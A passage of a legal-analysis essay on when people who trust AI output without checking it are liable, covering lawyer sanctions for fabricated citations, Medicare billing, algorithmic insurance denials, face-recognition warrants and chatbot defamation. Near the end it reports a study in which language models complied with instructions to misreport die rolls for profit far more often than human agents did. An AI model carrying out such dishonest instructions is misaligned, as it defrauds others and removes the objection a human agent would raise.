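*Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, shows what can count as exceptional circumstances. Richard Rollo had signed a brief with fabricated quotations, and at first blamed a paralegal's review. His correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Will, the judge, ordered Rollo and his firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, to explain why she should not sanction them. She wrote that a lawyer cannot satisfy the duty of inquiry by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program".

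Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that Will spared the firm because she treated its safeguards as exceptional circumstances, and ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 himself. Since July 2025 the firm had required an experienced lawyer to review anything an AI tool produced, and it had trained over 200 of its staff in AI ethics by the time Rollo filed the brief. A junior attorney and a paralegal had checked the citations, but Rollo had neither verified the authorities nor rechecked the citations after their review.

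There is a good argument for rewarding precautions that a firm took before the error, as this firm did and the firm in *Mata* did not. But Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was running its trial of the AI tool he used, so he was one of the people in charge of the safeguards he ignored. Policies and training are also becoming common. If having them is enough, the exception will soon cover most large firms, and individual lawyers will bear costs that Rule 11 was written to make their firms share.

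A firm can defend itself more easily when the judge relies on inherent power, because the judge must then find that the firm itself acted in bad faith. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, reprints a ruling that spared a large firm for this reason. The firm had paid its opponents more than $55,000 in legal fees, investigated the responsible lawyer's other filings and adopted a policy on checking citations. These steps deserve credit when a judge chooses a penalty, but the firm took them after the errors, so they prove little about its state of mind at the time of filing. Smaller practices have fared worse. Loudon (2026), in *Attorney, law firm sanctioned for AI mistakes in court filing*, reports that a New York lawyer and his firm received $10,500 in sanctions.

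### Clients, experts and opponents

Clients sometimes supply the fake cases themselves. NWSidebar's survey of sanctions describes an Oregon case in which one of the clients may have generated false citations with an unidentified AI tool. The judge blamed the lawyers anyway, because they had not looked the cases up in a citator, a standard service for checking that a decision exists and is still good law. The judge also struck the briefs without letting the lawyers file new ones, which hurt the clients too. In *Ader*, according to American Inns of Court's *Ethical Pitfalls in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the court made the defendants and their counsel compensate the plaintiff for the costs of the delay.

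Courts have said less about expert witnesses. NWSidebar reports that the plaintiff's lawyer in *Ledoux* submitted two expert reports with errors similar to those in her own filings. The court later excluded one of her experts, which deprived the client of evidence but did not require the expert to pay anything. A lawyer has to rely on an expert's scientific judgment to some extent, but can check whether an article cited in the report exists without any scientific training.

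Judges have also begun to criticise lawyers who fail to notice an opponent's fake cases. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* traces the trend to *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), where a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations and quotations. The court found the appeal frivolous but refused to award legal fees to the other side, whose lawyers had apparently not noticed the fabrications until the court pointed them out. In Minnesota, the judge in *Nuvola v. Wright* called a similar failure "troubling" but imposed no sanction, because the lawyer had not cited any fake cases himself.

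A dispute over custody of a dog had a harsher result. Leslie Ann Munoz's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter to the lawyer for her former partner, Joan Pablo Torres Campos. Torres's lawyer replied without noticing that the cases were fake, then cited them in a proposed court order, which the trial judge adopted. The appeals court agreed that the judge should not have relied on them but held that Torres had forfeited the argument. His lawyer had missed her opponent's error and then repeated it in a document she drafted herself.

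Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that punishing lawyers whose own filings are accurate is a slippery slope. He is right that Rule 11 gives little basis for punishing them, since they have certified nothing about their opponent's brief. Refusing them fees is easier to defend as a way to encourage checking, but it is a blunt method, because the winning side in *Noland* had to answer a frivolous appeal whether or not its lawyers spotted the fakes.

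Rewarding lawyers who find errors seems fairer. In *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street*, Barago (2026) reports that multiple courts have awarded them fees. The firm Sullivan & Cromwell told a court about errors in its own filings after opposing counsel pointed them out. Opponents may also go directly to the judge. Rollo complained that his opponents should have discussed the errors with him first, but Will replied that there is nothing to negotiate when citations are false.

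### Relying on a person and relying on a tool

Relying on someone else is most likely to succeed as a defence when that person supplied facts the lawyer had no reason to doubt. In *Braun v. Zhiguo Fu* (2015), which Castel distinguished from *Mata*, an associate signed a complaint that wrongly described the client as a shareholder of a company. The client had verified the complaint, and the firm's files appeared to support it. The judge found no bad faith. Lawyers naturally ask clients what they own, but a client has no special knowledge of whether a court decision exists.

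A lawyer who relied on a colleague's legal research can defeat an accusation of bad faith, as Michael Cohen's lawyer did, but this defense usually fails under an objective test. Relying on a reputable tool does not help much either. In a case before the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026), two lawyers for an online retailer signed a motion containing eight fake citations. Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI’s Fake Cites* (2026) reports that the citations came from one of the most widely used legal research tools. The lead lawyer still had to pay $4,000. According to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026), the other had to share his firm's new AI policy with a group of Philadelphia lawyers.

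None of the courts in these cases held a tool's vendor liable. Rule 11 lets courts sanction lawyers, law firms and parties, and a vendor is normally none of these. A lawyer or client who wanted the vendor to contribute would have to bring a separate claim.

### How much checking a tool needs

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, allows lawyers some reliance on AI tools. LawNext's *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI, ABA Says Lawyers Must Have* (2024) explains that lawyers must give AI output "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review", which depends on the tool and the task. They may check less if earlier testing provides a reasonable basis for trusting the results. Judges have in effect required a full check of citations in court filings, so this flexibility matters more for other work, such as summarising a client's documents for internal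 use.

In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) interprets the opinion using research on how people use automation. Appropriate reliance means accepting a tool's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. It can be measured for each task by how often a reviewer accepts correct output and how often the reviewer catches errors. The rate of catching errors can matter more than the tool's accuracy. Suppose 5% of a tool's citations are fake and a lawyer catches 98% of them, while 3% of its case summaries are wrong and the lawyer catches half. On average, 0.1 fake citations per 100 citations will survive review, compared with 1.5 wrong summaries per 100 summaries, even though the tool gets summaries wrong less often.

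Omissions are even harder to catch, because if a tool misses the most important precedent, nothing in its output reveals the gap, and the lawyer can find it only by redoing the research. Earlier tests may not help, because a tool that summarises short documents well may fail on long ones, and performance can change even within one named version of a model.

Williams argues that lawyers lack the evidence that Opinion 512 assumes they have. Existing studies measure how often particular tools fail, but not how serious the errors are or how easily reviewers catch them. Courts and bar associations have responded with policies, training and instructions to review carefully. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a firm's written policy required independent verification, but a lawyer still filed AI hallucinations. Williams wants computer scientists to build shared tests for legal tasks and software that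 lets lawyers test tools on their own documents.

A firm could start with a simpler record. For each use of a tool, it could note the task, the version, the type of document and the jurisdiction, all of which Williams considers necessary for interpreting test results. It could also note who checked the output and what errors they found. A few hundred entries would not establish a very low error rate, but they might justify lighter review of routine internal work. Such a log would also have shown the five lawyers in *Lexos* that no checker was listed. Firms may hesitate to keep one because it can be used against them. If a lawyer saw frequent errors in the log and then skipped the check, an opponent could use it to prove that the lawyer knew of the risk.

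## Recklessness in billing, insurance, policing and publishing

Lawyers certify to a court that they have made a reasonable inquiry, so a judge who finds a fake citation can start from that certificate. Different rules apply to a clinic that bills Medicare, an insurer that refuses a claim, a detective who applies for a warrant and a blogger who repeats an accusation against a senator. Recklessness matters under all of these rules, but outcomes vary widely for people who trusted a computer's output without checking it.

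### Billing the government

The False Claims Act is the main civil statute the US government uses against people who overcharge it. It covers anyone who "knowingly" submits a false claim, and private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf. A defendant who loses owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of more than $14,000 for each false claim. McGuireWoods' *AI-Assisted Billing Could Create FCA Pitfalls* (2026) reports that the government recovered over $6.8 billion in fiscal year 2025, 83% of it from health care.

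The False Claims Act defines "knowingly" to include actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard. The leading case on these terms is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc.* (2023). Government health programs often limited what they paid for a drug to the pharmacy's "usual and customary" price. Whistleblowers alleged that the SuperValu and Safeway pharmacies ran discount programs for years but reported their higher retail prices. They also had evidence that the companies believed the discounted prices were their usual and customary ones and tried to hide them from regulators.

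The Seventh Circuit had ruled for the pharmacies because a reasonable person could have read "usual and customary" their way. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this reasoning. It looked instead to what the defendant believed when it submitted the claim, so a company cannot defend itself by pointing to an honest mistake that somebody else might have made.

The Court described deliberate ignorance as being aware of a substantial risk that a statement is false and intentionally avoiding steps to confirm it. This is easier to prove than willful blindness under *Global-Tech*, which requires belief in a high probability. Deliberate ignorance also adds little to the Act, because reckless disregard covers people who are conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and submit the claim anyway, and the government does not have to show that they avoided checking.

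Suppose a clinic sends Medicare 10,000 claims a month. An AI tool reads the doctors' notes and chooses the billing codes, and nobody reviews the codes. In 8% of the claims, the tool chooses a code for a more complex visit than the notes support, which brings in an extra $60 per claim. The clinic overcharges Medicare by $48,000 a month on 800 claims, and the minimum penalties on those claims would exceed $11 million.

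If the owner sincerely believes the codes are right, perhaps because the vendor advertised a "clean claim" rate of 98%, the claims are still false but the clinic has a good defence. As McGuireWoods notes, that rate measures how often payers accept claims without further intervention or correction, and a payer can accept a wrong code. Misunderstanding the rate is careless, but carelessness alone does not violate the Act.

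In a footnote, the Court left open whether the Act also covers the objective form of recklessness described in *Farmer*, in which a risk is so obvious that the defendant should have known of it. If it does, an owner who never considered that the tool could make mistakes might still be liable.

Now suppose the billing manager compares 200 claims with the doctors' notes, finds 16 inflated codes and tells the owner, who changes nothing. The owner is then aware of a substantial risk and is reckless to keep billing. An owner who stopped the comparison halfway because the first results looked bad would be deliberately ignorant as well.

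Most real evidence will be less direct than the manager's report. According to McGuireWoods, billing tools commonly record confidence scores, exception reports and decisions to override a warning, and whistleblowers are typically insiders who can see these records. Staff can suppress warnings or change the confidence threshold to get claims out faster. A clinic that lowered the threshold after a month of warnings would struggle to claim that it trusted the tool.

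McGuireWoods also warns that vendor contracts often make the customer responsible for compliance and disclaim any promise of error-free service. It expects the government to treat such clauses as proof that the clinic knew of the tool's limitations. This seems overstated. The clauses do show that the clinic cannot shift its duty to the vendor, but almost every software contract contains a disclaimer, so having one is poor evidence that the clinic recognised a substantial risk in this tool.

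A vendor may also mislead its customers. According to the law firm Tucker Ellis, the Texas attorney general investigated Pieces Technologies, a health care AI company, concluded that its accuracy metrics were false and misleading, and reached a settlement with it. A hospital that believed such metrics would have a better defence than one that never asked for any.

Official guidance can make ignorance harder to claim. In February 2026 the inspector general of the US health department issued compliance guidance for Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare coverage and receive more money for sicker patients. Snell & Wilmer's *When the Algorithm Cuts Both Ways* (2026) quotes the guidance as warning that questions sent to physicians through electronic records, "including prompts generated by artificial intelligence algorithms", are potentially abusive. A prompt might suggest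 that a patient with swollen ankles has heart failure, and a busy doctor might click to accept it. The guidance is voluntary, and Parker Poe's *OIG Guidance Warns Physician Practices of Compliance Risks* (2026) notes that it does not prohibit AI. But a compliance officer who has read the guidance can hardly claim to be unaware of the risk of unsupported diagnoses.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

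Recent enforcement has mostly concerned people accused of using software to overcharge on purpose. In November 2025 Vohra, a large provider of wound care in nursing homes, and its owner agreed to pay $45 million in a settlement that involved no finding of liability. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Vohra Wound Physicians and its Owner Agree to Pay $45M* describes billing software that the company had allegedly programmed to charge for surgical removal of dead tissue regardless of which procedure the doctor had performed. The department also alleged in its complaint that the software filled the medical notes with ready-made sentences about the doctor's "clean surgical technique" that did not reflect what the doctor had entered.

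If those allegations were true, Vohra's managers had chosen the output rather than failed to check it. The case is still a warning to doctors who sign automatically generated notes, since a doctor who reads a description of surgery that never happened knows it is false.

Other cases more closely resemble reliance on unchecked AI output. Mondaq's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Settle Medicare Risk Adjustment Fraud Case for $556 Million* explains that the government alleged large-scale "mining" of records for diagnoses and additions to patients' charts, and suggests that AI tools for such work may attract attention next. ICD10monitor's *DOJ Announces $117.7 Million Settlement to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* reports that Aetna settled claims that it had failed to withdraw inaccurate diagnosis codes. AI was apparently not at issue, but the same theory would apply well to AI errors. A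 clinic that honestly trusted its AI tool and later learned of the errors could become liable for keeping the money.

A whistleblower suit against Aledade, a network of primary care practices, also names 19 of the practices that used its software. According to KFF Health News' *Whistleblower Accuses Aledade, Largest US Independent Primary Care Network, of Medicare Fraud*, the suit accuses the doctors of knowingly using the software to trigger illegal billings. Aledade declined to discuss individual allegations and said it would defend itself vigorously if necessary. Under *SuperValu*, the important question for the practices is what each believed about the codes, which could differ from one small office to the next.

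None of these cases settles whether the clinic that simply trusted its software is liable. Snell & Wilmer expect the government to argue that deploying AI without adequate validation or monitoring is reckless disregard. After *SuperValu*, the government would need evidence that somebody at the clinic recognised the risk, unless courts adopt the objective test that the Supreme Court left open.

### Bad faith in insurance

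In insurance law, bad faith means an insurer's unreasonable treatment of its own customer. An insurer usually owes the customer the unpaid benefits for an ordinary breach of contract. If it acted in bad faith, it can also owe damages for distress and sometimes punitive damages, because insurers would otherwise risk little by refusing valid claims.

The state of mind required for an insurer to be liable for denying a claim in bad faith varies. In *Anderson v. Continental Insurance* (1978), the Wisconsin Supreme Court required proof that the insurer had no reasonable basis for the denial and that it knew this or recklessly disregarded it. The court allowed juries to infer recklessness from an insurer's indifference to the facts or to the proof the customer submitted. In *Egan v. Mutual of Omaha* (1979), the California Supreme Court held that an insurer cannot deny a claim in good faith without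 thoroughly investigating the grounds for denial. Mutual had stopped paying disability benefits to a roofer injured in a fall, and it had neither consulted the doctors who treated him nor had its own doctor examine him.

An insurer that uses software to deny coverage without reading the patient's records looks vulnerable under either rule. But a customer in Wisconsin must also show that the denial itself had no reasonable basis. If the policy plainly excluded the treatment, a denial that nobody reviewed would still have a reasonable basis.

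### *Lokken* and the nH Predict algorithm

The best-known suit over algorithmic denials concerns patients on UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans who needed care after leaving hospital. One of them, Gene Lokken of Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. His estate and the other plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict in place of doctors. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) says the program compares a patient with similar patients to estimate how much care the patient needs. The plaintiffs say that employees had to follow these estimates or risk being fired, even when the patient's own doctor disagreed.

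They also allege that UnitedHealth knew the program was inaccurate, because appeals reversed over 90% of the claim denials and over 80% of the denials of advance approval that patients challenged. Even if accurate, these figures are not error rates for the program, because patients choose which denials to appeal and probably choose the ones that seem most clearly wrong. If patients appealed one denial in ten and won 90% of the time, the appeals would show errors in only 9% of all denials. The error rate among the denials they didn't appeal could be anywhere from zero to 100%. An appeal can also succeed because of new medical evidence.

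Still, an insurer that loses nine appeals out of ten has a strong reason to examine a sample of the denials that nobody appealed. If it avoids looking because it expects bad news, the case that it was reckless is much stronger than it would be on the reversal rate alone.

UnitedHealth disputes nearly all of this. In a 2024 brief, it denied using nH Predict at all. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* reports a fuller reply from UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum, which says that the program supports care and does not decide claims, and that qualified physicians judge medical necessity. The two replies are consistent if the first meant only that the program did not make coverage decisions. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group says that one of the reversal figures appears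 to come from data on the whole Medicare Advantage market, and denies that the other is true of its own refusals of advance approval.

The court may never decide whether UnitedHealth was reckless. In February 2025 Judge Tunheim dismissed the bad-faith claim and four others because the Medicare Act displaces state law on the same subject. He let the plaintiffs proceed with claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing. UnitedHealth had stated in its policies that its clinical staff and physicians made coverage decisions. A court can find a breach of that promise just by comparing it with what the company did, and an honest belief in the program's accuracy would be no defence.

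This also makes the company's internal procedures central to the case. Chipman and Graham (2026), in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, explain that the court allowed the plaintiffs to seek evidence because their claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its contractual promises. A judge ordered the company in March 2026 to disclose records on whether it had designed the technology to override doctors' clinical judgment, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*.

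In September 2026, the case was still in progress and the court had not certified a class. The *Scheduling Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their experts.

### The Cigna litigation

The suits against Cigna raise the question of what counts as a review. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna used a system called PXDX to flag claims in which the test did not match an approved diagnosis, and that company doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

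Cigna replied that PXDX is simple sorting technology rather than AI, that it speeds up payment for routine, inexpensive tests, and that ProPublica's account was misleading. Whether PXDX is AI matters little legally, because a doctor who signs a denial without opening the file has relied on software output either way. The argument about routine tests is stronger. If a policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses, and the claim lists none of them, a doctor may have nothing to judge. But the listed diagnosis can be incomplete, and a doctor who never opens the patient's file will not find out.

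Patients sued Cigna in California in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, arguing that their plans required a medical director to judge medical necessity. Many Americans get insurance through an employer, and the federal employee benefits law, ERISA, generally displaces state bad-faith claims against employer plans. Courts instead ask whether the insurer abused its discretion under the plan. In March 2025 Judge Drozd narrowed the case but let part of it proceed.

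Snell & Wilmer quote a federal regulation that requires a physician or other appropriate professional to review any Medicare Advantage denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The quoted passage sets no minimum review time. A signature after 1.2 seconds might satisfy a rule that required only a doctor's involvement, but another regulation requires the decision to draw on the patient's history and clinical notes, which nobody can read in that time.

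### Warrants and face recognition

In *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), the Supreme Court decided when a defendant can challenge the truth of what police told a judge to get a warrant. Officers investigating a rape had sworn that two of Jerome Franks's co-workers described his usual clothes to them. Franks wanted to call the co-workers to testify that they had never spoken to those officers, but the Delaware courts refused to hear the evidence.

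The Supreme Court held that a defendant is entitled to a hearing after making a substantial preliminary showing that the officer included a false statement in the warrant affidavit knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, and that the warrant depended on it. Negligence or an innocent mistake is not enough. If the defendant proves the claim at the hearing, the judge removes the false statement and decides whether the rest of the affidavit establishes probable cause. If it does not, the warrant is void and the evidence found with it is inadmissible.

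The Court did not define reckless disregard. Many lower courts borrow the definition from libel law and ask whether the officer seriously doubted the statement or had obvious reasons to doubt it. They also apply *Franks* to facts an officer left out. People arrested on a misleading warrant can rely on the same principles when they sue for damages.

Face-recognition software compares an image, often from a security camera, with a large set of photographs and returns the most similar faces. A search can go wrong even if the software is very good. If one person in 100,000 looks enough like a thief to match a blurred image, a set of five million photographs would contain about 50 innocent people who match. Even if the thief's photograph is in the set, a person picked at random from the matches has about a 2% chance of being the thief. If it is not in the set, every match is wrong. Detectives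 therefore need other evidence, such as proof that the person was near the scene of the theft.

Robert Williams's arrest shows how weak the evidence supporting a face recognition match can be. In 2020 Detroit police arrested him in front of his family for stealing watches, after a search matched a frame of security video to his old driving licence photograph. The search report stated that the result was an investigative lead, not probable cause. Before the arrest, the detective arranged for a security contractor to look at a set of photographs that included Williams's. She picked him, although she had seen the thief only on the video. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody.

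The contractor's choice added almost nothing to the match. The software had found Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so someone comparing photographs with the same video would naturally choose him too. A real eyewitness may make the same mistake for the same reason. In a *Franks* challenge, it would matter whether the detective told the judge who had made the identification and how. An officer who calls such a contractor a witness without saying that she saw only the video leaves out something the judge would obviously want to know.

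Detroit settled in 2024, so no court had to decide how reckless the detective was. The city paid Williams $300,000 and agreed that police would not arrest anyone based solely on a face-recognition result, or on a photo lineup that directly follows such a result without independent evidence.

*Franks* applies most clearly when an affidavit misdescribes a face recognition match. In 2022 police in Georgia jailed Randal Reid for several days on a Louisiana warrant over stolen handbags, although he said he had never been to Louisiana. The detective's affidavit attributed the identification to a "credible source" and did not mention face recognition. Reid sued and later settled. The detective may have sincerely believed that Reid was the thief, but knew where the name had come from, and a judge who reads "credible source" will probably imagine a person who recognised him. The office manager in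 the bakery case would have made a similar mistake by adding that the company had confirmed the date of the roof.

*Franks* is much less useful against an officer who describes the match honestly but checks nothing further. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. A facial recognition search had returned an old photograph of her, and the victim picked it from a lineup. Nobody had described the carjacker as visibly pregnant. A federal judge ruled for the detective in 2025.

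A victim's identification ordinarily gives police probable cause, and officers who have probable cause usually have no constitutional duty to look for evidence of innocence. Police could easily have looked at Woodruff before seeking a warrant. Failing to do so was careless, but *Franks* requires more than carelessness. An officer must have doubted the identification, or had obvious reasons to doubt it, and still presented it as reliable.

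### Repeating a chatbot's accusation

American libel law protects mistakes about public figures even more strongly. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials who sue must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court calls this actual malice, although the term does not refer to spite. The Court later extended the rule to other public figures. Both groups must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the ordinary civil one.

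In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the US Supreme Court held that failing to check a statement before publishing it is not enough to show recklessness. Phil St. Amant, a candidate for the US Senate, had read out on television a union member's statement that falsely implied a deputy sheriff had taken bribes. He did not know whether the union member was generally truthful, and he asked nobody else. The Court accepted that a prudent person might have investigated, but it required evidence that the publisher "in fact entertained serious doubts" about the truth of the statement.

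The Court thought public debate needed room for honest error, because people who fear having to prove every statement about an official may keep true ones to themselves. It recognised that the test might seem to reward ignorance by encouraging publishers not to inquire, and it limited the protection. A publisher's claim of good faith is unlikely to persuade a jury if the story was invented, was too improbable for anyone but a reckless person to circulate, or rested entirely on an unverified anonymous telephone call.

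*Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989) shows when a failure to investigate becomes actual malice. A newspaper in Hamilton, Ohio, reported a woman's claim that Daniel Connaughton, a candidate for judge, had offered her and her sister jobs and a holiday for helping him discredit his opponent's court. Connaughton and several others denied it. The paper never interviewed the sister, who had been present and could have confirmed or refuted the story. Connaughton supplied a tape of the original conversation, but nobody at the paper listened to it. The Court upheld the verdict against the paper. It held that "purposeful avoidance of the truth" differs from a mere failure to investigate, and that the jury could find the paper had decided not to learn facts that might show the story was false.

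*Global-Tech* requires deliberate actions to avoid knowledge. The libel rule is somewhat wider on this point because it can also cover an omission, such as leaving a tape unplayed. The omission was culpable because the newspaper had the tape, had heard the denials, and had every reason to expect that the tape would help.

Suppose a blogger asks a chatbot about a state senator and gets the false answer that an ethics commission fined her for taking bribes in 2019. The blogger posts this as fact. The commission publishes all its decisions on a website that takes a minute to search. If the blogger believed the answer, the senator will probably lose a defamation suit. Under *St. Amant*, the ease of the search matters only if it helps to show that the blogger had doubts.

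The senator's best argument is that a chatbot resembles an anonymous caller, because the blogger cannot tell where the accusation came from or whether any source exists. The comparison is sound as to the chatbot's reliability, but recklessness under *St. Amant* depends on what the blogger believed. People who receive an anonymous call know that they cannot identify the speaker, whereas many people assume that a chatbot is summarising something it has found. The argument will therefore work better against an experienced journalist who has written about hallucinations than against a retired teacher with a newsletter. A warning under the chat window that AI can make mistakes adds little to the argument, for the same reason that a vendor's standard disclaimer adds little.

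The result changes if the chatbot supplies a link to the commission's decision and the link doesn't work. A blogger who sees this, thinks the story may be invented and posts it without searching the website has serious doubts, which are enough for recklessness. Avoiding the website for fear of losing a good story would be strong evidence of those doubts. If the senator's office sends the commission's records the next day and the blogger repeats the accusation in a new post, the second post carries much more legal risk than the first.

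Disputes over this kind of republication have been less prominent than suits against AI companies. In one such suit, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT gave a journalist a false accusation against him. The journalist doubted the accusation, checked it and did not publish it. In Ireland, the broadcaster Dave Fanning sued two publishers, Microsoft and a site called BNN Breaking. Microsoft's MSN news page had carried a BNN article about another broadcaster's trial for sexual misconduct, with Fanning's photograph attached. BNN relied heavily on AI to produce its articles. Irish law has no actual malice rule, so Fanning does not have to prove that anyone doubted the photograph was the right one.

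Even in the United States, a private person has an easier case than the senator, because states may let private people recover for actual harm by proving negligence. A reasonable publisher would take a minute to search an official website before accusing someone of bribery.

### The same omission in each field

The table compares someone who sincerely trusted the output with someone who had a specific reason to doubt it. Neither checked the output, which was wrong.

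| Field | Sincerely trusted the output | Had a specific reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Billing the government | Probably not liable under the False Claims Act, unless courts accept an objective test | Liable if aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk |
| Insurance | May be liable for bad faith in some states; liable for breach of contract if the policy promised a human decision | Liable for bad faith if the denial had no reasonable basis and federal law does not displace the claim |
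| Policing | The warrant usually stands | The warrant fails if it depended on the doubtful statement |
| Publishing about a public figure | Not liable | Liable if the doubts were serious |

Except in insurance, sincerely trusting the AI's output is usually a defence, however easy it would have been to check. Billing, policing and publishing also define recklessness similarly, normally by whether the person actually had doubts. They differ more in the burden of proof. If jurors think it 60% likely that a clinic's owner doubted the billing codes, the government has proved that point, but the same likelihood that a blogger doubted an accusation is not enough for a senator suing the blogger.

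The four fields differ even more in what happens when nobody was reckless. Medicare can generally recover an overpayment without proving fraud, and a patient can sue for benefits their policy promised. A private person can sue a careless publisher for defamation. But a senator defamed by a careless blogger usually gets no damages, and neither does a person arrested after an honest but careless police investigation.

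The Supreme Court deliberately accepted that harm to public figures to protect political debate, and a senator can at least reply in public. The same leniency is harder to defend in policing, because checking a match before asking for a warrant takes an officer some time, while an unchecked match may put the wrong person in jail for days. Detroit's settlement deals with the problem more directly than *Franks* does, because it requires independent evidence before an arrest, whatever the officer believes about the match.

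## Why people do not check, and how others judge them

Sincere trust in AI output is often a defence, so it matters why people skip easy checks. The doctrine of willful blindness assumes that some of them suspect an error and choose not to find out. Economists and psychologists have tested whether people do this, and how often inattention is the better explanation.

### Choosing not to know

*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) introduced the standard experiment on chosen ignorance. One player, the chooser, picks option A or B, which sets the payments for the chooser and an anonymous second player. A coin flip has already decided which of two sets of payments applies.

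| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Interests conflict | Chooser $6, other player $1 | Chooser $5, other player $5 |
| Interests agree | Chooser $6, other player $5 | Chooser $5, other player $1 |

When choosers knew that their interests conflicted with the other player's, 74% gave up a dollar to pick the fair option, B. In another version, choosers did not know whether interests conflicted but could find out for free by clicking a button. About half of them didn't click. Among choosers whose interests did conflict with the other player's, only 37% now picked B, and everyone who had not clicked picked A.

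These figures come from Larson and Capra (2009), who repeated the experiment in a comment with the same main title. They suspected that some people had not bothered with an extra click, so they made choosers open one of two folders, one labeled as showing the other player's payments and the other as not showing them. Even then, 53% opened the folder that kept them ignorant. The sample had only 27 choosers, but a much larger meta-analysis by Vu and colleagues, *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), supports the result. It covers 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this type. In these, 40% avoided easily available information about how their choice would affect others, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when participants received the information automatically.

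Some people do avoid inconvenient facts, as the doctrine assumes, but many of those who didn't look had no such motive. Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, added a version in which the chooser's payment went to a third person. Choosers then gained nothing from either option, so they had no selfish choice to hide from themselves. In the first of four studies, 67% of choosers did not look in the ordinary version, compared with about 54% in the new one. Only this 13-point difference, about a fifth of those who did not look, can be attributed to protecting their self-image. The upper limit on that share ranged from 19% to 34% across the four studies.

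Exley and Kessler then looked for other explanations. When they changed the payments so that the chooser earned the same whatever happened, 47% still did not look. When people had to say whether they wanted the information before doing anything else, the figure fell to 25%. Laziness, confusion and inattention probably explain much of the difference.

If AI users resembled these participants, most who skipped a check would not have been avoiding the truth, and a court that inferred a guilty motive from the omission alone would usually be wrong. The percentages do not transfer to a courtroom, though. Most of these participants were playing for less than a dollar, while a lawyer who files a fake case risks a career. Participants were also told that there was a 50% chance of a conflict and shown where to find out. The office manager who sent the bakery a false date for the roof had no such prompt.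 Schwartz's situation in *Mata* was closer to theirs after Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find his cases.

Filing software could force a choice by requiring users to answer "Have you looked up every citation?" before they continue. Fewer people would skip the check through inattention, and a false "yes" would be much better evidence of what the lawyer knew than an unused search box.

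### Delegating to a machine

AI also lets people leave out how a system should reach the result they want. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a die-rolling task. Participants privately saw ten rolls and earned one cent per point reported, so they could earn more by overstating the rolls. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or used one of three ways to instruct a machine to do it.

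| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule saying what the machine should report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose a set of example reports to train the machine | About 50% |
| Turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, produced almost the same pattern. Köbis and colleagues think people cheat more when they can get a machine to do it without having to spell out the lie.

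The dial may exaggerate the effect. If only the accuracy end of its seven settings counted as honest, someone who picked a setting at random would be classed as honest about 14% of the time. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the numbers reported rather than sorting people into categories. This only partly answers the objection, because someone who carelessly left the dial near the middle would still have raised the average reported number.

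People who turned the dial to profit were not willfully blind in the legal sense, since they had seen the rolls and could guess what the machine would do with them. They resemble a landlord who tells an AI agent to get a lease signed without mentioning accuracy. The experiment shows that people are more likely to request dishonesty when they can give vague instructions, but it cannot show whether a particular landlord was vague in order to invite dishonesty or just to keep the instruction short.

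The result was milder when participants gave instructions in ordinary language. About a quarter of 390 participants asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked machines for more of it than they asked of people. But human agents often refused to cheat fully, even though they were paid to comply, whereas three of the four language models tested complied 98% of the time and the fourth 79%. Those models, which include GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and the rates may not hold for current ones. The difference matters for proof because an employee who objects to an instruction alerts the manager that something is wrong and can later serve as a witness, while a system that complies without comment does neither.

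### Accepting wrong output

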